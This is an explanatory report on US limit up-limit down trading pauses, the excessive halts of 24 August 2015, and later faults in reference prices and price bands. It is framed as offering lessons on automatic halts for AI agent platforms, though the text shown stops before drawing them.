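# The costs of false and excessive halts: the trading pauses of 24 August 2015 and their lessons for AI agent platforms

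## How automatic trading pauses work and when a pause counts as false or excessive

A trading pause is an automatic stop in the buying and selling of a security. Stock exchanges impose one when a price moves too far too fast, to give traders a few minutes to find out why and send new orders. In the United States the main rule for these pauses is limit up-limit down (LULD), which keeps trades in each security inside a moving band of prices and pauses trading if the price stays at the edge of the band. On 24 August 2015, when US shares opened sharply lower, LULD paused trading 1,278 times, mostly in funds that trade like shares. Many of those pauses did harm by removing prices that traders needed or interrupting a recovery.

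Companies that run AI agents also have to decide when to stop them automatically. An AI agent is a program, built on an AI model, that uses tools such as a web browser, a mailbox or a payment account to carry out a task over many steps. An agent platform is a service where agents act for users and deal with other agents, tools and businesses. The platform's operator can pause the agents. A workflow is a task whose steps depend on one another and are often divided among agents and outside services. Here, "halt" means either a trading pause or an automatic stop of an agent.

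### From the crash of May 2010 to LULD

LULD grew out of a crash that lasted about twenty minutes on 6 May 2010. US share prices were already down that day on worries about Greek government debt, and at about 2:40 p.m. they began to plunge. The main indexes lost more than 5% within five minutes, then regained more than 5% within the next ten. *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reports that about 86% of securities stayed within 10% of their 2:40 price. The other 14% fell further, some to one cent. Buyers had withdrawn to such an extent that sell orders were matched with "stub quotes", placeholder bids at absurdly low prices that dealers post only to satisfy a duty to quote.

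Moise and Flaherty, two SEC economists, report in *"Limit Up-Limit Down" Pilot Plan and Associated Events* (2017) that more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices 60% or more away from their 2:40 levels. The exchanges cancelled them all after the close. About 70% of the securities with cancelled trades were exchange-traded funds, whose shares trade on an exchange and follow the value of a basket of assets.

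The exchanges had a first remedy in place within five weeks. From 10 June 2010, the exchange that listed a stock had to pause trading in it for at least five minutes whenever its price moved 10% or more within five minutes. As the SEC's *New Stock-by-Stock Circuit Breakers* explains, the pause applied across all US markets. Previously, one exchange could stop or slow trading in a stock while others kept trading it, sometimes at drastically lower prices. These single-stock circuit breakers covered S&P 500 stocks at first and all but a few listed securities by June 2011.

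The earlier circuit breakers tripped only after a trade at an extreme price, so one mistaken trade could stop the market in a stock, and this happened throughout the trial. The SEC approved LULD as a replacement on 31 May 2012 (Federal Register, 2012). LULD is meant to prevent trades outside the band. It is triggered by a quote, which the SEC regarded as a steadier signal than a single trade, and there is a short waiting period before any pause. The exchanges phased the plan in from 8 April 2013 to 12 May 2014, so the complete system was fifteen months old in August 2015.

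### One pause, step by step

LULD starts from a reference price, normally the average price of all trades in the security over the last five minutes. Two central data processors, which combine quotes and trades from all the exchanges, calculate it. They replace the reference price only when the new average differs from the old one by at least 1%, and each reference price stands for at least 30 seconds. They then draw the bands:

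price band = reference price ± (reference price × percentage)

The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) gives the example of a stock with a reference price of $25.00 and a 5% band, which may trade between $23.75 and $26.25.

Suppose sellers now outnumber buyers. The best bid, the highest price at which anyone will buy, drops to $23.50. That is below the band, so the processors mark it as a bid nobody may trade against. Sellers keep lowering their prices until the best offer, the lowest price at which anyone will sell, reaches $23.75. The stock then enters a limit state, in which the reference price freezes and trades can happen only at $23.75. If buyers take everything on offer at that price within 15 seconds, or the sellers withdraw it, normal trading continues. If not, the listing exchange declares a five-minute pause on every US trading venue.

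During the pause, traders can still post orders, but no trades occur. The listing exchange then holds a reopening auction, which gathers the waiting orders and sets one price at which trading resumes. LULD's bands do not apply to this auction, so if bad news has made the stock worth $20, it can reopen near $20. The auction price becomes the new reference price. Under the 2015 rules, the listing exchange could extend a pause by another five minutes if it could not reopen the stock, and other venues could resume trading on their own ten minutes after the pause began. The exchanges later tightened that procedure.

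The 15-second wait is meant to separate sharp price moves caused by a brief absence of buyers, who return once they see a bargain, from those that reflect a real fall in the stock's value. The SEC intended the limit state to deal with the brief absences and the pause to deal with the real changes in value. Most limit states clear by themselves. The Operating Committee counted 97,195 in 2025, and about 11% ended in a pause, which made 10,763 pauses for the year, or 43 on an average trading day. The total for 24 August 2015 was about thirty times that daily average, although the bands and the number of listed funds have changed since.

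The 1% rule was one of two design details disputed before LULD began. If the five-minute average slides from $25.00 to $24.76, the change is less than 1%, so the reference price stays at $25.00 and the lower band at $23.75, only about 4.1% below the new average. A trade association for securities firms pointed out in a letter to the SEC that a 5% band would often work like a 4% one.

When prices fall, a stock enters a limit state only if the best offer reaches the lower band; a bid below the band is not enough. If the band lies between a bid of $23.50 and an offer of $26.00, the stock is in a "straddle state". Nobody can sell to the best bidder, yet the 15-second clock doesn't start. Deutsche Bank objected that the reason for a limit state was just as strong in that case. The exchanges kept the rule but let the listing exchange declare a pause manually. In a sample of less than four months,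 Moise and Flaherty found more than 4,000 straddle states that lasted over half an hour.

### The settings in August 2015

The width of the band depended on the security and the time of day. Tier 1 held the shares in the S&P 500 and Russell 1000 indexes, together with exchange-traded products that traded more than $2 million a day on average. Tier 2 held nearly everything else. The NYSE's *Volatility Mechanisms*, a fact sheet that the New York Stock Exchange issued in 2015, lists these bands for securities priced above $3:

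| Time of day | Tier 1 | Tier 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9:30–9:45 a.m. | 10% | 20% |
| 9:45 a.m.–3:35 p.m. | 5% | 10% |
| 3:35–4:00 p.m. | 10% | 20% |

Lower-priced securities had wider bands. So did leveraged products, which multiply the daily movement of an index. The exchanges multiplied the Tier 2 band by the same factor for these products and kept them out of Tier 1 whatever their volume. Ordinary funds had no such allowance. *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, a study for the SEC by Gerig and Murphy (2016), examined a sample of 926 exchange-traded funds. More than half were in Tier 1 and so had the same narrow bands as the largest companies.

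The bands were twice as wide at the start and end of the day because prices swing more then, but they narrowed abruptly at 9:45. Moise and Flaherty simulated a Tier 1 stock whose reference price had climbed to about $106 by that time. Its bands went from $95.40 and $116.60 just before 9:45 to $100.70 and $111.30 a moment later. A price that stayed at $112 would have been well inside the limits and then outside them. In real trading, they found that limit states and pauses clustered in the first fifteen minutes of the day and again in the five minutes after the bands narrowed.

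### The separate breaker for the whole market

LULD acts on one security at a time. A different rule, the market-wide circuit breaker, stops trading in all shares when the S&P 500 index falls far enough below its previous close. According to the SEC's *Investor Bulletin*, a fall of 7% or 13% before 3:25 p.m. stops the market for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% at any time closes it for the day. By August 2015, a market-wide breaker had stopped US share trading only once, on 27 October 1997.

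The market-wide circuit breaker did not trip on 24 August 2015 either. The S&P 500 fell by no more than 5.2% that day, according to the SEC staff summary that Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* reprints. The largest fund tracking it fell 7.8%, partly because the index still used Friday's closing prices for New York stocks that had not yet opened. Each security therefore paused or kept trading according to its own price band.

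### How an exchange-traded product normally keeps its price

Treating each security separately matters most for exchange-traded products (ETPs), because their prices can be judged only against other prices. An ETP is a fund or note that trades like a share and whose value follows a basket of assets, such as the 500 or so shares in the S&P 500. Most ETPs are exchange-traded funds (ETFs). An ETF share has a market price, which buyers and sellers set, and an underlying value, which is its portion of what the basket would sell for. Arbitrage, which means buying something where it is cheap and selling the same thing where it is expensive, keeps the two close, although nothing in the fund's rules forces them to match.

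Certain large dealers have an agreement with the fund that lets them exchange large blocks of fund shares for the basket, or the basket for fund shares. If the fund trades at $24.80 while its basket is worth $25.00 a share, a dealer can buy fund shares and sell the basket's shares at the same moment. The dealer then exchanges the fund shares for the basket and uses it to settle the sale, making 20 cents a share before costs. The buying pushes the fund's price up and the selling pushes the basket's down, until the gap no longer covers the dealer's costs. When the fund is more expensive than the basket, the dealer does the reverse.

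Usually nobody needs to exchange fund shares for the underlying basket. Market makers, firms that stand ready to buy and sell all day, continuously estimate the basket's value and offer to buy fund shares slightly below it and sell them slightly above it. When they buy shares from a hurried seller, they immediately offset the risk by selling the basket, an index future or a similar fund. To do this, they need current prices for the basket's assets and the ability to trade those assets or a close substitute. In May 2010, the CFTC and SEC were already asking whether dealers who could not offset their risk had stopped supporting ETFs during that month's crash.

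### Justified, false, excessive and missed halts

A halt is justified when the disturbance it is meant to stop is present and the halt prevents more harm than it causes. A pause during the crash of 2010 is a good candidate. At 2:45:28 p.m. the Chicago futures exchange's system paused the E-mini, the main future on the S&P 500, for five seconds, because the next trades would have set off a cascade of automatic sell orders. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, selling pressure then eased, buyers came back and prices steadied. The pause may not have caused this recovery, but the danger was real and trading stopped only briefly.

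A false halt is one triggered when the disturbance it is meant to stop is absent. In June 2010, days after the single-stock breakers began, shares of the Washington Post Company appeared to jump instantly from $460 to $919.18, and a breaker stopped trading. The jump was an erroneous trade, which the exchange cancelled. Moore (2010), in *Circuit breakers, yes. But how about the market breakers?*, counted this halt as a success for the new system. Another case in the same article undercuts that reading, because it shows that exchanges can cancel a bad trade while other trading continues. Later that month, someone sold Boeing shares by mistake at $38.77 when they had been trading at $68.77, and officials at two exchanges cancelled the trade without halting the stock.

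Halts are excessive when each one follows the rule but their number, repetition or timing makes them do more harm than they prevent. The pauses of 24 August 2015 are the leading example. The SEC had tested the design on past data beforehand and concluded that LULD "would not result in an excessive number of trading pauses". In one test, only one large index stock would have paused in three months. This testing was a sound check for ordinary days, but it gave little evidence about a morning when hundreds of related securities would hit their bands together.

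A missed halt occurs when a safeguard fails to pause trading during a real disturbance. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index, which then determined when the market-wide circuit breaker triggered, fell as low as about 9% below its previous close. The first threshold was 10%, so trading continued while some shares sold for a cent.

A narrower band reduces missed halts but causes more false ones, since it catches more real trouble and also stops more healthy trading. Excessive halts are harder to reduce by adjusting the band, because a halt can be correct under the rule and still do harm. LULD's test compares one security's quotes with one band for 15 seconds. It doesn't consider how many other securities have already stopped or who depends on this one for a price. CME Group, which runs the Chicago futures exchange, warned the SEC in 2011 that the plan was too poorly coordinated for a market-wide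 shock and would drive buyers and sellers away during one. In its Federal Register order, the SEC acknowledged that pauses in many securities at once could disrupt the calculation of indexes and trading in the products that follow them. It still approved the plan, reasoning that investors in individual shares needed the protection, and invited evidence during the trial.

Moise and Flaherty found that on ordinary days, prices tended to return after a pause to within the bands that had applied before it. Many pauses had therefore been triggered by brief shortages of buyers or sellers, which the 15-second limit state was supposed to absorb. The shortages were real, so these pauses were not false, but five minutes is a long time to stop trading over a shortage that may need only twenty or thirty seconds to end.

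## What happened on the morning of 24 August 2015

In August 2015, share prices were falling around the world as investors worried about China and global growth. InvestmentNews' *Slow down! Lessons from a flash crash* recounts that some Americans placed orders over the weekend to sell on Monday the 24th, without realising how far below Friday's closing price those orders might be filled. The main record of that Monday is *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015*, an 88-page research note that SEC staff published on 29 December 2015. Nadig (2015) pointed out in *Key Findings on the SEC's August 24 Data Dump* that the note is a factual account with no policy recommendations.

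### The opening minutes

US exchanges open at 9:30 a.m., but futures and some shares trade earlier. Before the open, the E-mini future fell to 5% below Friday's close, the lowest price its exchange allowed at that hour, and trading in it stopped from 9:25 to 9:30. *Strengthening U.S. equity market structure to better address extreme volatility* (Wilson, Pearson and colleagues, 2016), a report for the NYSE, found that early trading in shares was more than three times its usual volume. Before the exchanges opened, nearly 5% of all securities had already hit their lowest price of the day.

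SPY, the largest fund that tracks the S&P 500 and the most traded fund in the country, opened at 9:30, 5.2% below Friday's close. By 9:35 it had reached its low for the day, 7.8% down. By 9:40 it had climbed back above its opening price, so the plunge and first recovery took ten minutes, the length of two LULD pauses. It closed 4.2% down.

Many S&P 500 stocks had not yet opened on their home exchange. Nasdaq and NYSE Arca, the NYSE's electronic sister exchange where most ETPs are listed, open everything automatically at 9:30. On the NYSE, a designated dealer opens each stock and can wait if buy and sell orders are far out of balance. On an average day in 2015, 98% of NYSE stocks were open by 9:35. On 24 August, according to the SEC staff summary that Hedge Fund Alpha reprints, only 38% of the exchange's S&P 500 companies were open by then, and 86% by 9:45. Other venues traded these stocks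 in the meantime.

Hoping to open stocks faster, the NYSE had also suspended its rule that dealers must publish an expected price range before a volatile opening. BlackRock, which runs the iShares funds, argued in an analysis also reprinted by Hedge Fund Alpha that the suspension deprived traders of information when openings were running late.

Late openings can't explain all of the mispricing, though. QQQ, a large fund that holds only Nasdaq-listed shares, traded well below the value of its holdings until 9:37, even though all of those shares opened on time. Wilson and colleagues describe the late openings as at most a secondary factor in ETP prices. They were writing for the exchange that opened late, but the QQQ example supports their view.

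Between 9:30 and 9:45, more than 20% of the companies in the S&P 500 and more than 40% of those in the Nasdaq-100 fell to at least 10% below Friday's close. Of the 41 largest companies, 21 (51%) fell that far at some point in the day, compared with 30% of smaller ones. General Electric, JPMorgan and Ford each briefly lost more than 20%.

SEC staff found that 19.2% of ETPs fell by 20% or more, compared with 4.7% of company shares, as quoted in the National Law Review's *SEC Calls for Enhanced Scrutiny of Exchange-traded Funds (ETFs)*. In the preceding four weeks, ETPs had been less volatile than company shares.

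### Counting the halts

The day's 1,278 pauses compare with 39 on a typical day. Most of the pauses came in the first half hour. Wilson and colleagues divide them as follows:

| Type of security | Halts | In securities that usually trade over 1 million shares a day | In less active securities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NYSE-listed company shares | 78 | 55 | 23 |
| Nasdaq-listed company shares | 139 | 3 | 136 |
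| ETPs | 1,061 | 44 | 1,017 |
| Total | 1,278 | 102 | 1,176 |

Of the halts, 999 were in 302 securities listed on NYSE Arca. Many securities paused again soon after they reopened. Seventy-nine paused five times or more and accounted for 552 halts, over two-fifths of the day's total. More than 60% of all halts occurred while prices were rising, and bad reference prices seem to have triggered many of the early ones.

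The SEC staff also counted 1,278 halts but put 1,058 in ETPs and 220 in other securities, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* (2016). The NYSE figures are 1,061 and 217, so three halts were probably classified differently. *The ETF Stress Test of August 24, 2015*, a critical comment letter to the SEC, gives a lower total of 1,237, with 1,046 in ETPs, and doesn't explain the difference. The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* mistakenly places all 1,278 halts in 327 ETPs. That is the number of ETPs that paused, but they had only 1,058 of the halts.

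Gerig and Murphy found that 302 of 1,569 ETFs paused. Their count covers ETFs on every exchange and is unrelated to the NYSE's figure of 302, which covers only securities listed on Arca.

Despite these differences, ETPs accounted for between 83% and 85% of the halts in every count, though they made up less than a fifth of the securities traded. Still, about 80% of ETPs did not pause at all.

### A rush of sell orders and a shortage of buyers

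A market order is an instruction to trade immediately at the best price available, whatever that is. A stop-loss order becomes a market order to sell when the price falls to a level the investor has chosen. In a steep fall, each sale can push the price low enough to trigger more stop-loss orders.

Between 9:30 and 10:00, market orders accounted for 6.5 times as many traded shares on the NYSE as in an average July session, and 7.7 times as many for ETPs on NYSE Arca. BlackRock's figure of four times the normal level covers the whole day. Nobody knows how many of these orders began as stop-loss orders, because brokers usually hold stop-loss orders and send the exchange an ordinary market order once the price reaches the stop level.

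At the same time, there were far fewer orders waiting to absorb the selling. Wilson and colleagues found that the number of shares on offer at the best buying and selling prices was 35% lower than in July for the 100 most active NYSE stocks, 50% lower for the top 100 on Nasdaq and 79% lower for SPY. The SEC staff looked only at the opening minutes and included orders up to 19 cents from the best price. By that measure, displayed liquidity, meaning the shares that visible orders offer to buy or sell, had shrunk by more than 70% for the largest companies and more than 90% for ETPs. ETP trading volume was at least five times its usual level, so the amount of trading per share of displayed liquidity in these funds was roughly fifty times normal.

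Market makers gave the NYSE several reasons for pulling back, including the loss of the prices they used to value funds and the risk that an exchange would cancel one side of a deal. Suppose a firm bought a fund at $96.00 and sold it at $96.10, and the exchange later cancelled the purchase as an obvious error but let the sale stand. If the fund had recovered to $103 by then, the firm would have to buy the shares again at that price and would lose $6.90 on each. The exchanges ended up cancelling very few trades, but market makers couldn't know that at 9:35.

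Restrictions on short selling, the sale of borrowed shares, also made it harder for market makers to hedge the purchase of a fund by selling its basket. The restrictions took effect in more than 2,000 securities that day, mostly before 9:45. Short sellers in those securities could generally sell only above the best bid, so they could not sell immediately to the buyers already waiting.

Market participants disagreed about whether stop-loss orders caused the crash or only made it visible. The NYSE decided to stop accepting them, although brokers, rather than the exchange, held most of them. CFA Institute's *Did Investor Stop Orders or Liquidity Disincentives Cause Aug ’15 Flash Crash?* (2016) reports that Dennis Dick, a trader, told an SEC advisory committee that the stop orders and halts were symptoms rather than causes. He blamed firms that fill small investors' orders away from the exchanges,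 often for a price improvement of a hundredth of a cent. In his view, this discourages people from posting the public orders that would cushion a fall. Jamil Nazarali of the trading firm Citadel Securities told the committee that he disagreed with almost all of Dick's argument.

According to the NYSE report, on the morning of 24 August the firms that normally fill small investors' orders in-house sent an unusually large share of those orders to the exchanges, where few buyers were waiting. This fits Dick's account of how the selling reached the exchanges, but it doesn't establish that there would have been more buyers if those firms had never existed.

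### Which funds paused

Most funds traded without a halt that morning. Gerig and Murphy tried to find out how the halted funds differed from the rest. They started with all 1,569 US-listed ETFs and removed 246 that were mostly leveraged funds with unusual price bands, then another 397 that had incomplete data or had not traded in the first hour of each of the four previous Mondays. Of the remaining 926, 231 paused at least once, and 180 of those paused for the first time before 9:45.

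They measured each fund's volume spike by dividing its trading in the first hour by the average for the four previous Mondays. For the drop in liquidity, they compared the orders waiting in the first minute with those on the same Mondays. They also calculated how closely each fund had followed the S&P 500 over the previous 40 trading days. They then ranked the funds by each measure, split them into quarters, and worked out a risk ratio:

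risk ratio = share of funds that paused in the top quarter ÷ share that paused in the bottom quarter

| Measure | Risk ratio |
| --- | --- |
| Correlation with the S&P 500 | 21.3 |
| Volume spike | 7.3 |
| Drop in liquidity | 5.2 |
| Market value of the fund | 2.6 |
| Usual liquidity | 1.3 (not statistically significant) |
| Usual daily trading in dollars | 1.2 (not statistically significant) |
| Usual volatility | 0.7 (not statistically significant) |
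| Turnover | 0.3 |

Turnover is the proportion of a fund's shares that change hands on an average day. Funds in the top quarter for turnover were about a third as likely to pause as those in the bottom quarter.

The figure of 21 is so high partly because few funds in the bottom quarter paused. Gerig and Murphy's ratios imply that about 55% of the funds most correlated with the S&P 500 paused, compared with less than 3% of the least correlated. Bond and commodity funds have low correlations with the index, and there was little reason for their prices to plunge that morning. Only 4% of them paused, compared with 51% of the more heavily traded funds that held US shares. Much of the result therefore reflects whether a fund held US shares. The results barely changed when Gerig and Murphy used the Nasdaq-100 or a total-market index instead, so the pattern does not seem to be specific to the S&P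 500.

Gerig and Murphy next used regression, which estimates the effect of each property while holding the others constant. A fund's market value no longer predicted a pause, and neither did its usual dollar volume, volatility or liquidity, but its correlation with the S&P 500 still did. A fund that moved exactly with the index was 36 percentage points more likely to pause than one with no correlation. The gap shrank to 28 points when they added the volume spike and the drop in liquidity, so those two factors account for only part of it. The full model explained about a fifth of the variation in which funds paused.

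Two nearly identical funds show why turnover may matter. SPY and IVV both track the S&P 500, and both had about 3.5 times their usual volume in the first hour. IVV fell as much as 26% below Friday's close and paused twice, while SPY never paused. Liquidity fell somewhat more in IVV, but the big difference was in turnover. On an average day, about 14% of SPY's shares changed hands, compared with 1.2% of IVV's. The SEC staff found the same pattern when they sorted large and medium-sized US share funds into four groups by turnover. Only six of those funds' 322 halts were in the group with the highest turnover.

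As a final test, Gerig and Murphy took the 20 ETFs most correlated with the S&P 500 and used a simpler model to rank them by their estimated chance of pausing. The seven that had paused all ranked above the thirteen that had not. This is weaker evidence than a test on new funds would be, because the model was fitted partly on these same funds. The model also gave one fund a 130% chance of pausing, which is impossible and shows that a linear model fits poorly at the extremes.

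Gerig and Murphy describe the volume spikes and liquidity drops as causes of the extreme price moves, but their study design can't establish that. They measured volume over the whole first hour, and most of the funds that paused did so within the first fifteen minutes, so some of the extra trading may have come after a pause, perhaps because of it. The liquidity measure is less prone to this problem because it covers only the first minute. Public data also didn't show who was selling or which market makers had withdrawn. The study can't explain the repeated halts either, because it records only whether a fund paused, not how many times.

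### What investors lost

The Guggenheim S&P 500 Equal Weight ETF (RSP) is one of the best-documented cases. It holds the S&P 500 companies in equal amounts, had about $10 billion in assets and usually traded more than a million shares a day. It closed on Friday at $76.38 and opened on Monday at $72.52. Within half a minute it had fallen far enough to trigger a trading pause.

Over the next hour, trading in RSP paused ten times, four times on the way down and six on the way up. Nadig (2015), in *Understanding ETF "Flash Crashes"*, calculated that the fund was open for 2 minutes and 29 seconds of that hour, in which 4,079 trades took place. Some were below $50, and the lowest price was $43.77. He estimated that the fund's holdings were never worth less than $71 a share. That estimate is rough, because many of the underlying shares were trading erratically, but it implies a fall of about 7%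 from Friday, close to SPY's. Anyone who sold at $50 gave up at least $21 a share, or about 30% of what the holdings were worth.

Theodore Feight, a financial adviser in Michigan, had set a stop-loss order on an iShares fund of US value stocks at $108.69, about 14% below Friday's close. The shares sold at $87.32, and the fund finished the day at $121.18, according to a *Wall Street Journal* account quoted in A Wealth of Common Sense's *The ETF Flash Crash* (2015). Without the order, the loss for the day would have been 4.3% instead of 31%. InvestmentNews reported that Feight's clients lost $5.5 million within three minutes of the open.

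A Wealth of Common Sense blames such losses on the investors' choice of order, and Feight could have set a minimum price. But if the market falls straight past the minimum and stays below it, the investor still holds the fund.

The total losses are hard to estimate. According to the comment letter to the SEC, RSP lost more than $4 billion in value at one point, but that figure applies the lowest price to every share in the fund. Investors who held their shares recovered most of that value within hours. The people who sold during the brief openings bore the lasting losses, and the buyers in those trades gained.

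The pauses may also have prevented steeper price falls. The comment letter found that 81 of the 227 ETPs in which exchanges cancelled trades after the crash of May 2010 paused in August 2015, and it argued that many would have collapsed again without the pauses. Nobody can test that claim directly. But exchanges cancelled the trades of the worst-hit sellers in 2010 and let nearly all trades stand in 2015, including sales of RSP at little more than half of Friday's price.

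## How false halts are set off: bad reference prices, faulty data and misread extremes

Some of the early pauses on 24 August probably protected nobody, because the price band was in the wrong place. An automatic halt compares current conditions with a baseline, a stored estimate of what is normal. LULD's baseline is the reference price. If the baseline is wrong, an ordinary price looks extreme and trading stops without good reason.

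### Reference prices from quotes nobody would trade on

In 2015, the first reference price of the day was normally the price of the opening auction on the listing exchange. Many thinly traded securities had no trade in that auction, so the exchange opened them with a quote, its best bid and best offer, and the midpoint of the two became the reference price. The midpoint is a good estimate of value when the bid and offer are close together, but it can be far off when they are not.

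Suppose a small fund closed yesterday at $20. Nobody trades it in the opening auction, and the only orders are a bid at $10 and an offer at $50, so the reference price is their midpoint, $30. The 20% band that applied to Tier 2 securities in the first fifteen minutes then limits trades to between $24 and $36, which excludes the fund's ordinary price of $20. A seller willing to take $20 can lower the displayed offer only to the lower band of $24, which starts a limit state. Nobody will pay $24 for something worth $20, so the exchange pauses the fund 15 seconds later, although its value hasn't changed since yesterday.

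Less extreme quotes can also produce a bad reference price. In a notice printed in the Federal Register (2016), the exchanges described a market maker who thinks a security is worth about $10 and quotes a bid of $7 and an offer of $13. The midpoint is $10, which is the right reference price. If a buyer then bids $10, the midpoint rises to $11.50, so the reference price becomes less accurate even though the new bid is a better guide to the security's value. The opening band runs from $9.20 to $13.80, which still includes $10. At 9:45 the band narrows to between $10.35 and $12.65, and the security pauses immediately if sellers are offering it near $10.

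One exchange-traded note that tracked energy prices paused 111 times in 2014, mostly at 9:45. James Angel, a finance professor who assessed LULD for the exchanges, found that for long stretches of that year, the note's opening lower band was often above that day's closing price.

Between April 2013 and September 2015, Nasdaq-listed stocks paused 9,118 times before anyone had traded them that day. In 5,404 of those cases, nobody traded the stock all day. On NYSE Arca in the first half of 2015, an average of 119 Tier 2 securities a day began with a reference price from a skewed quote, and about 11 of them paused. Tier 2 securities with a good first reference price had about one such pause among them every fifty trading days.

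Pausing a stock that nobody is trading does little direct harm, but the exchanges complained that these pauses hid the important ones. On a volatile day, traders had to search a long list of idle securities for the few with a large order imbalance, where someone was needed to take the other side.

### Amendment 10 and its results

The exchanges proposed a simple remedy, the tenth amendment to the LULD plan. When a security opens without a trade, the first reference price is now the previous day's closing price on its listing exchange, or the last sale if there is no such close. The SEC received no comment letters and approved the change on 21 April 2016. Its reason, given in the Federal Register's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Tenth Amendment*, was that the change could prevent pauses "not indicative of extraordinary volatility".

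The exchanges defended using the previous day's close as the reference price for stocks that open without a trade, even though a quote is more recent. They argued that a quote carries current information only when people want to trade, and in that case there is usually an opening trade to use instead. The morning of 24 August supports their argument, since about 250 Nasdaq-listed stocks opened without a trade, compared with roughly 550 on a normal day that year.

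The exchanges tested the idea on past data before proposing it. For Nasdaq, they took every listed stock that had opened without a trade on 182 days between January and September 2015, an average of 526 stocks a day. They followed each one from 9:30 until its first trade or pause and checked whether it would have paused under each rule. The average results per day were:

| | Pauses with the previous close | Doesn't pause with the previous close |
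| --- | --- | --- |
| Pauses with the midpoint | 0.8 stocks | 10.7 stocks |
| Doesn't pause with the midpoint | 1.3 stocks | 512.7 stocks |

The number of stocks pausing would have fallen from 11.5 a day to 2.1, which the exchanges call an 83% reduction. The 1.3 stocks in the bottom row show the remedy's drawback. Suppose a Tier 2 fund closed at $20 and overnight news has cut its value to $17.60. The midpoint of a quote around $17.60 would be a sound reference price, but the previous close gives a band of $18 to $22 once the opening period ends, so the fund may pause at a price that traders already accept.

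The NYSE tested a slightly different rule that kept the midpoint when the quote was narrow and used the earlier price otherwise. On NYSE Arca, this rule would have removed 90.5% of the Tier 2 pauses that began with a skewed quote. That estimate is conservative because the NYSE counted every simulated limit state as a pause, while according to Nasdaq only about five in eight limit states led to a pause.

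Wilson and colleagues summed up the prediction as 80–90% fewer spurious halts. That figure does not apply to the 1,278 pauses of 24 August. In the NYSE's simulation of that day, the new rule would have prevented only seven of the 78 pauses in NYSE-listed company shares. Bad reference prices mainly affected thinly traded securities, and many of the pauses that morning followed real and violent price moves.

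The exchanges also considered waiting until 9:32 to set the first reference price. In a sample of NYSE Arca funds, this would have cut the gap between bid and offer at the wide end of the range from 34% to about 6%. But it would also have left securities without a band for the first two minutes of trading, and the exchanges rejected it. They also rejected the NYSE's check on the width of the quote, arguing that a narrow quote can still be far from a security's value and that each extra step in the calculation adds another way for it to fail.

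The measured effect came close to the forecast. Hughes, in *The Effect of Amendment 10 of the “Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan*, compared the frequency of trading pauses before and after the amendment took effect and found a drop of more than 75%. The drop was larger in Tier 2 securities and in the first half hour of trading, which the amendment was meant to affect, than in Tier 1 securities and later in the day. Calmer markets in the later period could also have reduced the number of pauses, but they are a less natural explanation for this pattern.

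The rule still applies, according to the LULD Plan Operating Committee, but it doesn't prevent every bad first price. On 24 January 2023, a manual error in the NYSE's disaster-recovery settings led the exchange to start trading 2,824 of its 3,421 listed securities without attempting an opening auction. According to the exchange's statement in Markets Media's *Resolution of NYSE Opening Auctions Technical Issue* (2023), the first trade in each security then became its reference price, and no band limited that trade. If a stock worth $100 first traded at $90, a 5% band would run from $85.50 to $94.50, and the correct price would fall outside it.

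Trading paused in about 84 securities. Not all of those halts were false, since some stocks really were trading at scattered prices without an auction to bring orders together. The exchange later cancelled about 4,341 trades in 251 securities.

### Wrong price bands on 3 June 2024

Price bands can be wrong even when the reference price is sound, if the software that calculates or distributes the bands fails. The Consolidated Tape Association (CTA) oversees the central data processor for securities listed on the NYSE's exchanges. Bradham, Doherty and Reinicke (2024), in *An apparent NYSE malfunction caused Berkshire Hathaway stock to plunge 99%*, reported that on the morning of 3 June 2024 the CTA was introducing a software change that governed which opening prices appeared on the feed. The processor sent out wrong price bands, the exchanges applied them, and trading stopped in about 40 stocks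 that did not need a pause.

In a statement quoted by The Stack (2024), CTA said that a problem between 9:30 and 10:27 "may have been related to a new software release". The link is fairly convincing because the trouble ended when CTA switched to its backup data centre, which was still running the previous version. CTA then restored that version in the main data centre for the next day's trading.

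The best-known stock affected was Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's company, whose Class A shares had closed on Friday at $627,400. At about 9:50, roughly a dozen trades went through at $185.10. A working LULD band would have blocked them, because its lower limit would have been $559,800, 10% below the earlier price of about $622,000. The safeguard therefore failed to prevent trades at absurd prices in Berkshire on the same morning that it halted healthy trading in other stocks.

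Wrong bands may not fully explain those trades. Joe Saluzzi, co-founder of the brokerage Themis Trading, objected that even without a correct band, a sale should have used up all the better bids before reaching $185.

The NYSE stopped trading in Berkshire soon after the plunge, which was reasonable because trading had plainly gone wrong though the company's value had not changed. That evening the exchange announced that it would cancel all trades at or below $603,718.30, with no right of appeal (Pringle, 2024, *Traders who scooped up Warren Buffett’s Berkshire Hathaway shares*). This threshold is 3% below $622,390, which fits the exchange's usual 3% test for an obviously mistaken trade.

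The halt then led to a second round of losses, which Galik (2024), who runs the brokerage Interactive Brokers, described to the SEC on its behalf in *Rulemaking Suggestions in Light of the Events of June 3, 2024*. Trading in Berkshire stayed halted for nearly two hours, and data feeds showed $185 as the last price throughout because the exchange had not yet cancelled the bad trades. Small investors saw what looked like an extraordinary bargain and placed market orders to buy.

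When trading resumed at 11:35, those orders pushed the opening price to $648,000, about 4% above its level before the fault. Within 98 seconds the price reached $741,971, and some customers bought at that peak. The price then fell more than $100,000 in seconds and finished the day at $631,110.

LULD did not prevent the spike because its reference price moved with the market price. A 10% band around $648,000 ends at $712,800, so the reference price must have risen to at least $674,500 before anyone could trade at $741,971. The exchanges concluded that they had no power to cancel these trades because all of them were inside the published band. Galik put the losses of traders, brokers and the NYSE's own group at tens of millions of dollars. His firm had asked for the trades to be cancelled and wanted the rules changed, so he was not neutral, but the sequence of prices supports his complaint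 about the moving reference price.

### Sorting the wrong halts from the right ones

At 11 a.m. the NYSE's list showed more than 60 stocks with LULD pauses, and a spokesperson linked up to 40 of them to the fault, according to Axios' *New York Stock Exchange glitch triggers trading halts* (2024). FTF News quoted a notice that 49 securities were potentially affected. At 1:02 p.m., more than two and a half hours after the bands were correct again, the exchange was still working out which halts had been erroneous, according to TipRanks' *NYSE evaluating which LULD halts were erroneous for potential busts*.

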